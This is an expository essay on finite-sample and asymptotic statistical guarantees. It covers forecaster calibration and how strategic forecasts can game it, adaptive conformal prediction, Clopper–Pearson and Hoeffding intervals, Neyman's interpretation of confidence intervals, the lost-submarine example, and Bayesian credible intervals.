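A forecaster can be calibrated without being informative, so an average calibration error of one percentage point does not mean that a forecast is usually about one point off. Dagan and colleagues give the example of a period in which it rains every day in the first half and never in the second. A forecaster who announces 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who announces 100% in the first half and 0% in the second.

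The methods that beat T^(2/3) also depend on deliberately wrong forecasts. Suppose that on days when the forecaster announced 50%, the true probabilities were a little higher, and these gaps now add up to 3 days of rain. If the forecaster knows that the probability of rain today is 10%, the construction that Dai and Fishelson use can still have it announce 50%. This is 40 points too high, so it reduces the accumulated gap from 3 to 2.6. After five such days the gap is 1 and the corrections stop, since the rule only cancels gaps larger than 1. Calibration at 50% has improved, but on each of those five days the forecaster announced a figure it knew to be badly wrong. The proof assumes that the forecaster knows the true probabilities. Zhang's algorithm applies the same kind of procedure to its own estimates, and it too can announce a figure far from its estimate.

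Honest forecasts can score worse than dishonest ones. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) considers outcomes in blocks of three: a fair coin flip, then a certain 0, then a certain 1. The honest forecasts are 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 30,000 rounds there are 10,000 coin flips, and the number of 1s among them typically differs from 5,000 by about 40, so the honest forecaster has a cumulative error of about 40. A strategic forecaster also announces 50% for the coin flip, then announces 50% again for the certain 0 if the flip was 1, or for the certain 1 if the flip was 0. Exactly half of the outcomes with a 50% forecast are then 1s, so the calibration error is zero, even though the forecaster said 50% for 10,000 outcomes that were known in advance.

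The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes, distinguishes the strategic forecaster from the honest one. Lower is better, and the honest forecaster scores 2,500 while the strategic one scores 5,000. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which a forecaster can optimize only by reporting honest probabilities. But such rules do not measure calibration alone, because even a perfect forecaster of coin flips has a score that grows in proportion to T.

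The problem matters in practice when people use calibration to judge forecasters. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who misstates a tumor risk to look better calibrated, and proposes a measure under which honest reports are optimal when all forecasts come in one batch. For forecasts in sequence, Haghtalab and colleagues compute the smooth calibration error on a random half of the rounds, so the forecaster cannot know which past errors will count. They prove that honest forecasts come within a constant factor of the best possible score.

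### Long-run coverage and the empty rule

The same gap between the average and the single case appears with prediction sets. The standard methods assume exchangeable data, which drifting populations violate. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption and adjust the sets as they go. For a 90% target, the method starts with a level of 0.1, the miss rate at which it aims. After each round it updates the level:

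new level = old level + γ × (0.1 − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the last set failed to contain the outcome and 0 if it did contain it, and γ is a step size. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, so the next set is larger. A success raises it by 0.001, so the next set is slightly smaller.

The proof that the miss rate approaches 10% uses no probability theory. If the level falls below 0, the method returns the set of all possible outcomes, which cannot miss, so the level rises again. If the level exceeds 1, the method returns the empty set, which always misses, so the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Over T steps, the updates add up to a total change in the level of γ × (0.1T − number of misses). Since this change is at most 0.9 + γ in size, the share of misses differs from 0.1 by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γT), which is 91/T when γ = 0.01. *Online Conformal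 Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) uses a variant of the same argument and notes that the user can calculate the realized deviation exactly after the run, because the final level is observable.

This strong guarantee holds for every sequence of outcomes, at every T, with no randomness and no hidden constant. But a rule that ignores the data can achieve a tighter bound. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes such a rule, and *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a version of it as a baseline. For a 90% target, the rule returns the set of all possible outcomes nine times, then the empty set once, and repeats. Its coverage is exactly 90% after every tenth round, and in between, the number of misses is never more than 0.9 from its target.

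| Rounds T | Largest possible deviation from 90%, adaptive method with γ = 0.01 | Largest possible deviation, alternating rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 points (no guarantee in practice) | 0.9 points |
| 1,000 | 9.1 points | 0.09 points |
| 10,000 | 0.91 points | 0.009 points |

The alternating rule has a guarantee about 100 times as tight, but its sets carry no information about the outcome. For a yes/no question, it outputs {yes, no} nine times and then the empty set once. Each set is certain either to contain the outcome or to miss it, so none has a 90% chance of being right.

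A large step size can push the adaptive method towards the same behavior. With γ = 0.1, the bound improves from 91/T to 10/T, but each miss lowers the level by 0.09. Two misses in a row at the start therefore take it from 0.1 to −0.08, and the next set contains every possible outcome. A smaller step gives steadier sets but a weaker bound. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes that convergence of the long-run frequency does not rule out vacuous solutions or ensure reliable coverage at any individual time.

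Ruling out the alternating rule requires a second criterion that penalizes uninformative sets. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* uses regret, the rule's total loss minus that of the best fixed set size chosen in hindsight, where the loss penalizes both misses and overly large sets. The alternating rule's regret grows in proportion to T, while a sensible method's grows more slowly. Regret against an arbitrary sequence is still a total over many rounds, and it often has no direct connection to the coverage a user gets from one particular set of training data.

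## The case for guarantees that hold at every sample size

A tester with 100 marks needs a guarantee that holds for 100 marks. Chen and Chen (2013), in *Exact Methods for Multistage Estimation of a Binomial Proportion*, argue that any asymptotic method introduces an unknown error, because the user always has a finite number of samples. They ask instead for coverage above the nominal level at every value of the unknown proportion. Hulsman points out that this matters most in medicine and other safety-critical fields, where black-box predictors are hard to use because their guarantees usually hold only in the limit or under strong assumptions about the data.

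Simulation, which supporters of limit theorems propose as a way to check coverage, tests only the accuracies the tester tries, and coverage can change abruptly between them. With 100 questions, an interval method has only 101 possible outputs, one for each score. When θ crosses the end of one of these intervals, the coverage jumps by the probability of that score. Chen and Chen therefore bound the miss rate over a whole range of values. If θ lies between a and b, an estimate that is too low is most probable at a, and one that is too high is most probable at b, so two probabilities computed at the ends bound the miss rate everywhere in between. A computer keeps splitting the range from 0 to 1 until every piece has a bound below 5% or the miss rate in some piece certainly exceeds 5%. If every piece passes, the calculation proves 95% coverage for that n and all θ.

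### Inverting a test: the Clopper–Pearson interval

For a single benchmark of fixed size, no such search is necessary. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, described limits for a proportion that are correct in a specified percentage of repeated samples. Their method tests every possible accuracy and rejects those at which a model would have less than a 2.5% chance of scoring at least as high as the observed score, or less than a 2.5% chance of scoring at least as low. The accuracies that remain form the interval. For the tester's score of 88 out of 100, it runs from 0.800 to 0.936. A model with accuracy 0.800 would score 88 or more with probability 2.5%, and one with accuracy 0.936 would score 88 or less with probability 2.5%.

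Software computes the two ends of the interval as quantiles of beta distributions. If all n answers are right, the lower end is 0.025^(1/n), so ten right answers out of ten give [0.69, 1], while the standard interval shrinks to the single point 1.

The MIT course notes *Confidence Intervals for the binomial parameter p* (2015) contain a short proof that the coverage exceeds 95% for every θ. The lower end of the interval rises with the score. Let K be the highest score whose interval starts at or below the true accuracy θ. The interval lies entirely above θ only if the model scores K + 1 or more. A model whose accuracy equaled the lower end for K + 1 would score that high with probability exactly 2.5%. But θ is smaller than that lower end, and a less accurate model is less likely to reach K + 1, so the actual probability is below 2.5%. By the same argument, the interval lies entirely below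 θ with probability less than 2.5%, so it misses θ less than 5% of the time. The proof takes no limit and works for any n.

The excess coverage arises when part of the 5% error allowance can't be used. If θ is above 0.964, even a perfect score out of 100 gives an interval that starts below θ, so one of the two 2.5% allowances goes unused and the coverage is at least 97.5%. At θ = 0.95 and n = 100, the Clopper–Pearson interval has coverage of 98.3%, compared with 87.7% for the standard interval. In an example from the MIT notes, with θ = 0.5 and n = 40, the figures are 96.2% and 91.9%. Because coverage jumps whenever θ crosses an endpoint of a possible interval, no method can have coverage of exactly 95% at every θ.

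### Any mean with a known range: Hoeffding's inequality

The Clopper–Pearson interval applies only to yes/no marks, but some benchmarks give partial credit. Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, covers any independent observations that lie in a known range, such as scores between 0 and 1. Its proof, like that of the central limit theorem, uses the average of an exponential to turn a sum into a product, but it uses an upper bound instead of taking a limit.

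Suppose the sample mean exceeds the true mean by at least ε. Then the sum of the n deviations from the true mean is at least nε, and for any t > 0, e raised to t times this sum is at least e^(tnε). A non-negative quantity with average A reaches a level c with probability at most A/c, so the probability of such an error is at most the average of the exponential divided by e^(tnε). Because the observations are independent, that average is a product of n factors, one for each observation. Hoeffding proved that each factor is at most e^(t²/8) for any distribution between 0 and 1. The bound is therefore e^(nt²/8 − tnε), which is smallest at t = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). Errors in the other direction have the same bound, so the probability that the mean is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to α gives an interval with half-width

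√(ln(2/α) / (2n)).

For α = 0.05 and n = 100, this is √(3.689/200) = 0.136, so 88 right answers give [0.744, 1].

Hoeffding's interval is wide because it allows for the largest variance that data between 0 and 1 can have, which is that of a fair coin. Even for a fair coin it is 1.39 times as wide as the standard interval, and at an accuracy of 0.88 it is 2.13 times as wide. These ratios stay the same as n grows, because both widths shrink as 1/√n. The coverage of Hoeffding's 95% interval therefore does not approach 95% with more data, and for a fair coin it tends to 99.3%.

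Waudby-Smith and Ramdas used betting to build a narrower interval with the same kind of guarantee, which Shekhar and Ramdas (2026) describe in *Tighter Confidence Intervals under Without Replacement Sampling via Empirical Rate Functions*. For each candidate mean m, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on the observations at odds that would be fair if m were the true mean. If m is the true mean, the gambler's expected wealth stays at $1, so their wealth reaches $20 with probability at most 5%. The interval contains every m for which the gambler ends with less than $20. A betting strategy that makes money quickly when m is false keeps the interval narrow.

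### A threshold from ranks: split conformal prediction

Many users want to know about the next case and not about a mean. Suppose a model predicts how many minutes a repair will take, and the developer has 99 past repairs that the model did not see in training. Split conformal prediction turns the model's point predictions into intervals in three steps:

1. Compute an error score for each calibration case, here the absolute difference between the predicted and actual time.
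2. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For n = 99 and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest.
3. For a new case, return every outcome whose score is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 25 minutes and the model predicts 60, the interval is 35 to 85 minutes.

The score can be almost any measure of how badly an outcome fits the model. For a yes/no question, it can be 1 minus the probability the model gives to an answer. The set then contains every answer with a high enough probability.

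Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give several proofs that this method has marginal coverage of at least 1 − α. The simplest ranks the new case's score, which the user cannot yet see, among the n calibration scores. Assume for now that no two scores are equal, and let k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. If the n + 1 cases are exchangeable, so are their scores, and the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is below the threshold exactly when at most k − 1 calibration scores are smaller than it, which means that its rank is at most k. This has probability k/(n + 1).

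Rounding up makes k at least (1 − α)(n + 1) but less than (1 − α)(n + 1) + 1. Dividing by n + 1 gives

1 − α ≤ coverage < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the coverage is exactly 90%, and with 1,000 it is 901/1,001, or 90.01%. The argument does not depend on the model or the distribution of the data.

Ties affect only the upper bound. If the user breaks them at random, the new score is still equally likely to have any rank, and a rank of k or less still puts it at or below the threshold. But a new score with a higher rank may also equal the threshold, which adds coverage. In an extreme case, the score is 0 when the model's answer is right and 1 when it is wrong. If the model is right 95% of the time, the threshold is either 0, which gives 95% coverage, or 1, which gives 100%, so a method with a 90% target always has at least 95% coverage.

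The "+ 1" matters when data are scarce. With 10 calibration cases, a developer might take the 9th smallest score as the threshold, since 90% of the calibration scores are at or below it. The new score would fall under that threshold with probability 9/11, or 82%. The conformal rule takes the 10th smallest score, which raises the probability to 10/11, or 91%. With fewer than 19 cases and a 95% target, k is larger than n, and the method must return every possible outcome.

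The guarantee requires exchangeability, which fails if the new repairs come from a different kind of building. The developer's own choices can also make it fail. In an example from Angelopoulos and colleagues, a developer compares two models on the calibration set and keeps the one with the smaller error. This favours a model whose calibration errors happen to be small, so the theorem no longer applies. The probability is also an average over calibration sets, so for any single set it may be above or below 90%.

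The coverage guarantee does not limit the size of the prediction sets, since a poor model has large errors and needs wide intervals to cover them. Holding back data for calibration can make the model worse. Full conformal prediction uses all the data for both training and calibration, but the user must retrain the model for every candidate outcome.

### The price, and the complaint that it is too high

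The three methods give up different amounts of precision for the guarantee. In *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, Thulin (2013) calculated that the expected width of the Clopper–Pearson interval exceeds that of the best approximate intervals by about 1/n, and that to this order the difference depends on neither θ nor the confidence level. The difference is one percentage point for 100 questions and ten points for 10. In an example from Park and Leemis with 3 successes in 10 trials, the Clopper–Pearson interval is [0.067, 0.652] and the Wilson interval is [0.108, 0.603], which is 9 points narrower, roughly as the formula predicts.

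Thulin also measured how many extra observations the guarantee requires. A tester who expects an accuracy of 0.88 and wants an interval 5 points wide needs about 690 questions with Clopper–Pearson and about 650 with the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian interval that many statisticians recommend as a default.

Statisticians have often called exact intervals too conservative. They argue that a 95% level should describe average coverage over the possible values of θ, because coverage may be lowest near 0 or 1, at values few people care about. The bootstrap and other common methods also reach their nominal level only approximately. A guaranteed minimum is approximate too if the model of the data is an approximation, as it is for any benchmark whose marks are not independent.

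Thulin answers that yes/no data often do follow the binomial distribution, unlike most data that people model with continuous distributions. When they do, the user can have a real guarantee. Approximate intervals can fall short of their stated coverage even with a lot of data. For 250 observations and values of θ between 0.01 and 0.99, the minimum coverage is about 88% for the Jeffreys interval and 93% for the Wilson interval. Even at 2,000 observations, neither minimum is above 94%. The shortfalls are mostly near the ends of the range, so they are a greater concern when testing a model with 99% accuracy than one with 60%.

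Making an approximate interval exact removes its advantage. Thulin lowered the Jeffreys interval's α until its minimum coverage reached 95%. For an expected width of 4 percentage points at θ = 0.5, the corrected interval needs about 186 more observations than Clopper–Pearson. Some exact intervals are shorter than Clopper–Pearson, but the shortest can produce a 90% interval that is not inside the 95% interval for the same data, and another sometimes consists of two separate pieces.

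The complaint is stronger against Hoeffding's interval, which remains too wide at every n. The interval also requires a known range. If scores lie between 0 and 600 seconds, the half-width at n = 100 is 81 seconds, and if the user cannot name a maximum, the formula gives no interval. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that some restriction of this kind is unavoidable for means. The complaint hardly applies to split conformal prediction, whose coverage exceeds the target by less than 1/(n + 1) when there are no ties.

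### Valid at every n and exact in the limit

Derumigny and colleagues answer the complaint by widening the standard interval. The widened interval's coverage is never below the nominal level and approaches that level as n grows. The usual 95% interval multiplies the standard error by 1.96, the 97.5% point of the normal distribution. When the variance is known, they instead use the point at 97.5% + δ, where δ is a Berry–Esseen bound or a refinement of one. As n grows, δ tends to zero and the multiplier approaches 1.96. When the variance is unknown, they widen the interval a little more to allow for the error in estimating it.

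The bound δ depends on the kurtosis of the data, for which the user must supply an upper limit. Derumigny and colleagues suggest 9, which covers the normal, uniform, logistic and many other common distributions. For yes/no marks the kurtosis is 1/(θ(1 − θ)) − 3, so a limit of 9 means assuming that θ lies between 0.092 and 0.908. The marks of a model with an accuracy of 0.95 have a kurtosis of 18, so the guarantee does not cover them. Their impossibility result for yes/no marks shows that the assumption cannot be dropped.

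They tested the interval on data from an exponential distribution, which is skewed and has a kurtosis of 9. The table shows the coverage of 90% intervals across 20,000 simulated datasets at each sample size.

| n | Widened interval | Standard interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 98.1% | 90.1% |
| 10,000 | 96.3% | 90.3% |
| 50,000 | 92.7% | 89.9% |
| 100,000 | 91.8% | 90.0% |
| 200,000 | 91.0% | 89.9% |

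The widened interval's coverage approaches 90% slowly. The standard interval's coverage was already within 0.3 points of 90% at a sample size of 5,000, so for these data the widening made the coverage less accurate. In return, the user gains a guarantee for every distribution with a kurtosis of at most 9, including any on which the standard interval does worse.

When the sample is too small, δ is so large that the percentage point the method needs would be above 100%, and the interval becomes the entire real line. With a limit of 9 on the kurtosis and the tuning Derumigny and colleagues use in most of their simulations, the highest confidence level the method can reach is 74% with 1,000 observations and 93% with 5,000. A 95% interval needs nearly 10,000, so the tester with 100 marks gets no information from the method.

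An interval that covers the whole real line is always valid, so a guarantee at every n can be as uninformative as an asymptotic one. Derumigny and colleagues use this fact in a general proof. If a method's coverage converges at a uniform rate over a class of distributions, they return the whole line until n is large enough and then use the method at a slightly higher confidence level. The result is valid at every n and exact in the limit, but the proof alone does not produce a practical interval. Users may also be tempted to estimate the kurtosis from the data instead of assuming a bound on it, which removes the finite-sample guarantee and leaves only an asymptotic one.

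### Between the two kinds of guarantee

Shekhar and Ramdas study data drawn from a finite population. Suppose a tester has a benchmark of 1,000 questions, can mark only 500 of the model's replies, chosen at random without replacement, and wants to know the score on all 1,000. Hoeffding's interval remains valid, with a half-width of 6.1 points, but it would not shrink to zero even if the tester marked every reply. In 1974 Serfling corrected for this by replacing the sample size n with n/(1 − (n − 1)/N), where N is the population size, which reduces the half-width to 4.3 points. For a model with 88% accuracy, the interval from the central limit theorem has a half-width of about 2.0 points.

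Shekhar and Ramdas first derive an interval that is valid at every N but requires knowing the distribution of the whole population. To make it usable, they replace that distribution with the sample's and add a small margin. In their simulations with N = 1,000 and n = 500, the resulting interval's width is about midway between those of the central limit theorem interval and a finite-sample interval.

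The strength of its guarantee also lies between the two. In a sequence of ever larger populations, with an interval for each, there is with probability one some size beyond which the usable interval always contains the one based on the full population. If the allowed error rate shrinks fast enough as N grows, for example as 1/N², the usable intervals miss only finitely many times. The standard interval lacks this property because, at a fixed 95% level, it may go on missing forever.

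But with 1/N² the allowed error at N = 1,000 is one in a million, so the interval is wider. At a fixed 95% level, the theorem guarantees only that the coverage is at least 95% in the limit. The size beyond which the intervals behave well is random, and the theorem does not give it, so a tester with a single population of 1,000 questions cannot tell whether 1,000 is large enough.

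## The case for judging the data in hand

Suppose the tester chooses the Clopper–Pearson interval, [0.800, 0.936], because its coverage is at least 95% at every sample size. That guarantee is a property of the rule that turns a score into an interval. It would be the same if the model had scored 60 or 99, so it isn't specific to the 88 right answers. Some statisticians and philosophers conclude that such guarantees, whether asymptotic or finite-sample, are not by themselves statements about the result in hand.

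### One draw from a pack of cards

The philosopher Charles Peirce described the difficulty in 1878. A man must draw one card from one of two packs, and he will never draw again. One pack has 25 red cards and one black, and the other has 25 black and one red. A red card brings him eternal happiness and a black one eternal misery. He should clearly choose the mostly red pack. But Peirce defined probability as the share of successes in an endless series of similar cases. A single draw is either red or black, so on this definition the probability of 25 in 26 seems to give the man no reason for his choice.

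In *Peirce's Puzzle and Logical Sentiment*, Cheng describes Peirce's solution as a social sentiment. The man must care about everyone who could ever face such a choice, and he acts as a member of that community. If they all pick the mostly red pack, about 96% of them will be happy. This gives a reason to a man who cares about the others, but it doesn't explain why a man who cares only about himself would be just as foolish to pick the mostly black pack.

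Adding up all the risks in one person's life does not help much, because there are only finitely many of them too. A statistician who publishes 100 independent 95% intervals in a career can expect five to miss the true value, but has about a 3% chance that ten or more will.

Salmon (1955), in *The short run*, took long-run probabilities as known and looked for a rule for applying them to a short run. Salmon argued that the whole significance of probability theory depends on solving this problem, because otherwise nobody can say why probabilities should guide practical decisions.

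Most people would say that the man could draw any of 26 cards, that he has no reason to expect one more than another, and that 25 of them are red. This answer uses 25/26 to measure how strongly he should expect red on this draw. Bayesians use probability in this sense, which Peirce's definition excludes.

### Neyman's answer

Jerzy Neyman, who invented confidence intervals, accepted that the guarantee does not carry over to a single result. In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937), he gave the statistician three steps: collect the sample, compute the two limits, and state that the unknown quantity lies between them. With a confidence coefficient of 99%, about 99% of these statements will be true in the long run. The tester does not have to imagine repeating this benchmark, because the problems can all be different and the long run can consist of every interval the tester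 ever computes.

Neyman then asked whether, once a sample has given the limits 1 and 2, the unknown lies between them with probability 99%. He answered "obviously in the negative". The unknown is a constant, so it either lies between 1 and 2 or does not, and the probability is 1 or 0. He compared it to the thousandth decimal of π, which he did not know but which no random experiment determines. In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, Neyman (1977) showed that putting observed limits of 1 and 3 and a true value of 5 into the coverage formula gives the absurd claim that 5 lies between 1 and 3 with probability 95%. Even so, surveys have found that researchers often read intervals this way.

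On this view a confidence interval is part of a policy, and the statistician judges the policy by its error rate. The error rate is enough for Peirce's man while he is choosing a pack. But suppose he has drawn a card from the mostly red pack, and it lies face down with a scratch on its back. He knows that only two cards in the pack are scratched, the black one and one of the red ones. His chance of happiness is now one half, although the policy of choosing this pack still succeeds 25 times in 26.

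Valid intervals from the same data can also contradict each other. Neyman imagined two consultants giving a government agency 95% intervals of [1, 3] and [4, 5] for the same quantity. He advised the agency to choose between the two methods by comparing their long-run properties.

In one of Neyman's own examples, the data can show that a particular interval is wrong. A computer draws ten numbers uniformly between 0 and an unknown θ. One method multiplies their average by 1.54 and 2.86 to get a 90% interval, and the other uses the interval from the largest number to 1.26 times that number. In 100 simulated experiments, both methods' intervals contained θ about 90% of the time, but those based on the largest number were much narrower. Now suppose the average is 50 and the largest number is 150. The first method gives [77, 143], which cannot contain θ because θ is at least 150. Such outcomes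 are rare, and the method still has 90% coverage.

### The lost submarine

Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016) make the same point in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, using an example from 1939. A 10-metre submarine has lost contact with its support ship, and its rescue hatch is exactly halfway along its length. Two bubbles rise from independent random points along the hull, so each surfaces within 5 metres of the hatch. The rescuers have one chance to drop a line. The stretch between the bubbles is a 50% confidence interval for the hatch's position, because the bubbles come from opposite sides of the hatch half the time.

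The rescuers can also see the gap d between the bubbles. Given the gap, the left-hand bubble is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 metres to the left of the hatch to 5 − d metres to its right. The hatch lies between the bubbles for d metres of this 10 − d metre range. If d is below 5, the interval therefore contains the hatch with probability d/(10 − d), which is 11% for a gap of 1 metre. If d is 5 or more, the bubbles must be on opposite sides of the hatch, so the interval is certain to contain it. The 50% is an average over these cases. The gap is below 5 metres three times out of four, and the interval then contains the hatch one time in three. In the remaining quarter of cases, it always does. In conformal prediction, coverage with one calibration set can similarly differ from average coverage.

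Two other 50% methods behave differently. One returns the midpoint of the bubbles plus or minus 1.46 metres, which has the usual form of an estimate plus or minus a fixed multiple of its standard error. The other uses the fact that the hatch must be within 5 metres of both bubbles. This limits the hatch to a stretch of 10 − d metres, and the method returns the middle half of that stretch.

| Gap d (metres) | Coverage, between the bubbles | Coverage, midpoint ± 1.46 m | Coverage, middle half | Width of the middle half |
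|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 31% | 50% | 4.75 m |
| 1 | 11% | 33% | 50% | 4.5 m |
| 2.5 | 33% | 39% | 50% | 3.75 m |
| 5 | 100% | 59% | 50% | 2.5 m |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.5 m |

Statisticians usually compare confidence intervals with the same coverage by how rarely they contain false values. The best method by this standard uses the stretch between the bubbles when they are less than 5 metres apart, and the full range of possible hatch positions otherwise. Its intervals are 2.5 metres wide on average, compared with 2.9 metres for the fixed-width method and 3.3 for the middle half. But it returns the interval [1, 1.5] both when the bubbles surface at 1 and 1.5 and when they surface at −3.5 and 6. The interval has a 5% chance of containing the hatch in the first case and is certain to contain it in the second.

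The method still has an advantage for a rescue service that answers thousands of calls and must search every metre of its interval. The service would find half the submarines while searching an average of only 2.5 metres per call. It saves effort by searching very little when the bubbles are close together, which is when the position is most uncertain. The service might accept this for the same reason that Peirce's man acts for his community, but a crew whose bubbles surfaced half a metre apart would not.

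Morey and colleagues find the same problem in a method psychologists use to compute an interval for the share of variation in an experiment that comes from differences between groups. With three groups of ten people and almost identical group averages, the 68% interval can be [0, 0.01], which looks like a very precise finding that the share is nearly zero. If the test statistic falls from 0.175 to 0.174, the interval is empty. A Bayesian interval from the same data is much wider. The method keeps its coverage by producing intervals that are far too narrow, or empty, on some datasets.

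### The Bayesian answer and its price

A Bayesian multiplies the prior probability of each possible value by its likelihood, the probability of the observed data under that value, and rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives the posterior distribution, and a 95% credible interval contains 95% of its probability. For the submarine, a prior that treats all locations alike makes every position within the possible 10 − d metres equally probable, so the middle half in the table is a 50% credible interval. With bubbles at 1 and 1.5, it runs from −1.125 to 3.625. Among the methods that Morey and colleagues compare, only this one justifies saying that the hatch is in the interval with probability 50%.

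With a uniform prior on the accuracy θ, the tester's 88 right answers out of 100 give a 95% credible interval of [0.802, 0.930]. The Wilson interval is the same to three decimals, but the tester can say that θ lies in the credible interval with 95% probability, given the prior.

The statement is only as good as the prior. If the tester instead expects an accuracy near 0.70, as strongly as if they had already seen 70 right answers out of 100, the same 88 right answers give the interval [0.731, 0.843]. If the true accuracy is 0.88, intervals computed with this prior contain it on only about one benchmark in 700.

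A 95% credible interval also has a long-run guarantee. Over many problems in which the true values vary as the prior describes, 95% of these intervals contain the true value. This guarantee requires a correct prior, while the Clopper–Pearson guarantee holds at every θ.

Neyman raised two objections to the use of priors in 1937. He argued that the unknown quantity is usually a constant, so it has no distribution for a prior to describe, and that when it does vary, nobody knows its distribution. He objected to where the prior comes from, and called the Bayesian solution theoretically perfect when the distribution is known.

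In 1977 he described an intermediate case, a clinic that measures the blood sugar of thousands of patients. Their true values do have a distribution, and Herbert Robbins's empirical Bayes method estimates it from all the measurements, although measurement error makes this difficult. A tester who has evaluated hundreds of comparable models could build a prior in the same way, but a tester with a new kind of model and a new kind of question has to assume one.

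### Where the two kinds of interval agree

As data accumulate, the prior usually matters less. The table shows 95% intervals for a model that gets 88% of its questions right. The sceptical prior is centred on 0.70 and carries as much weight as 100 earlier answers.

| Questions | Standard interval | Credible, uniform prior | Credible, sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | [0.816, 0.944] | [0.802, 0.930] | [0.731, 0.843] |
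| 1,000 | [0.860, 0.900] | [0.858, 0.899] | [0.843, 0.883] |
| 10,000 | [0.874, 0.886] | [0.873, 0.886] | [0.872, 0.885] |

The general result is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. With enough data, the log likelihood is nearly quadratic and a smooth prior is nearly flat over the range of plausible values. The posterior is then close to a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with standard deviation equal to the usual standard error. In the limit, the credible interval and the standard confidence interval are the same for any smooth prior that does not rule out the true value.

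The theorem lets a user of the standard interval interpret it in the Bayesian way, but only approximately. With the sceptical prior, there is still a difference of almost two percentage points after 1,000 questions.

For some models the two intervals never agree. If the submarine released 100 bubbles, the possible positions of the hatch would span 0.2 metres on average, and a 95% credible interval would be slightly shorter. The standard interval around the bubbles' average position would be 1.1 metres wide. With 10,000 bubbles, the standard interval would be about 60 times as wide as the credible interval. The theorem does not apply because the likelihood drops abruptly to zero at the edge of the possible positions, so it never becomes quadratic.

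At the other extreme, for the mean of normally distributed data, a suitable flat prior gives a credible interval identical to the usual confidence interval at every sample size. Morey and colleagues warn against generalizing from this case, because the match has to be proved for each method. They also argue that anyone who wants the Bayesian interpretation should use Bayesian methods throughout.

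### Conditioning without a prior

A frequentist can also use the gap between the bubbles. The gap's distribution is the same wherever the hatch is, so the gap alone carries no information about the hatch's location. But it determines how precisely the two bubbles locate the hatch. Ronald Fisher argued that when such a feature identifies subsets of samples with different coverage, those subsets are relevant to the inference. The frequentist can then require 50% coverage for each gap separately. The middle half of the possible positions meets this requirement, so the conditional frequentist and the Bayesian with a flat prior give the rescuers the same interval. The frequentist's 50% is still a frequency, but among submarines whose bubbles are the same distance apart.

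This approach gives longer intervals on average, 3.3 metres instead of 2.5, and it requires a feature of the data whose distribution does not depend on the parameter. The tester's 100 marks have no useful feature of this kind. Under the usual model only the number of right answers matters, and its distribution depends on θ. Conditioning on the score of 88 fixes the interval, so the conditional coverage is 1 if θ lies between 0.800 and 0.936 and 0 otherwise, as Neyman held.

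### Confidence as a forecast

In *Confidence as Forecast* (February 2026), Lee proposes that a frequentist should treat the confidence level as a forecast. The statistician does not know whether the interval contains θ, but can give that event a probability and be scored on it. Under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, the best constant forecast for an interval with exactly 95% coverage is 0.95, whatever θ is. Lee reads Neyman's instruction to state that the interval contains θ as a forecast of 1, which scores worse on average.

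The difference is small for a 95% interval, 0.0475 versus 0.05, but larger for a 50% interval, 0.25 versus 0.5. Neyman did not offer his statement as a probability, so the comparison shows less about his theory than about what a statistician should do when asked for one.

The forecast can change with the data. Suppose the coverage given some observable feature of the sample is the same for every θ. Lee proves that this conditional coverage is then the best forecast based on that feature, for every θ and without a prior. For the submarine, the interval between the bubbles should get a forecast of 33% when it is 2.5 metres wide. In Lee's simulations, forecasts based on this interval's width reduced the average Brier score from 0.25 to about 0.12.

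The right forecast also depends on what the forecaster can see. If the rescuers publish only the interval [1, 1.5] from the method with the shortest intervals, a reader should forecast 10%, because such an interval usually comes from bubbles half a metre apart and occasionally from bubbles 9.5 metres apart. Someone who saw the bubbles would forecast 5% in the first case and 100% in the second.

This also answers an objection from Morey and colleagues. Two 50% intervals for the hatch can have the same centre and different widths. If each had a 50% chance of containing the hatch, the part of the wider interval outside the narrower one would have no chance of containing it. This contradiction arises only if the forecaster ignores the gap between the bubbles. When the gap is 1 metre, the stretch between the bubbles has an 11% chance of containing the hatch and the fixed-width interval has a 33%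 chance, so the part of the fixed-width interval outside the bubbles has a chance of about 21%.

Lee also uses the example of a shell game to defend the forecast. A street performer hides three ranges of dollar amounts under three cups, and exactly one range contains a secret sum. The player picks a cup, the performer removes a losing cup from the other two, and the player may switch. Switching wins two times in three. A player who thinks only that a cup either wins or loses has no reason to switch.

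But Neyman could accept this too, because the shuffling makes the position of the winning cup random. Lee adds that the odds stay the same after the player turns the cups over and sees, say, $30–50 under the new cup and $10–29 under the old one. That is true only if the player knows nothing about the sums performers usually hide. After watching twenty games without a prize above $29, a sensible player would use that knowledge as a prior and want the old cup back.

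Lee concedes that in most real problems, coverage conditional on any feature of the data depends on θ, and then recommends the nominal level as the default. For familiar models such as normal data, Lee justifies this by arguing that the width of the interval carries no information about coverage. But Morey and colleagues cite earlier work on Student's interval, the usual interval for a mean when the standard deviation is unknown, which found that wider intervals contain the mean more often.

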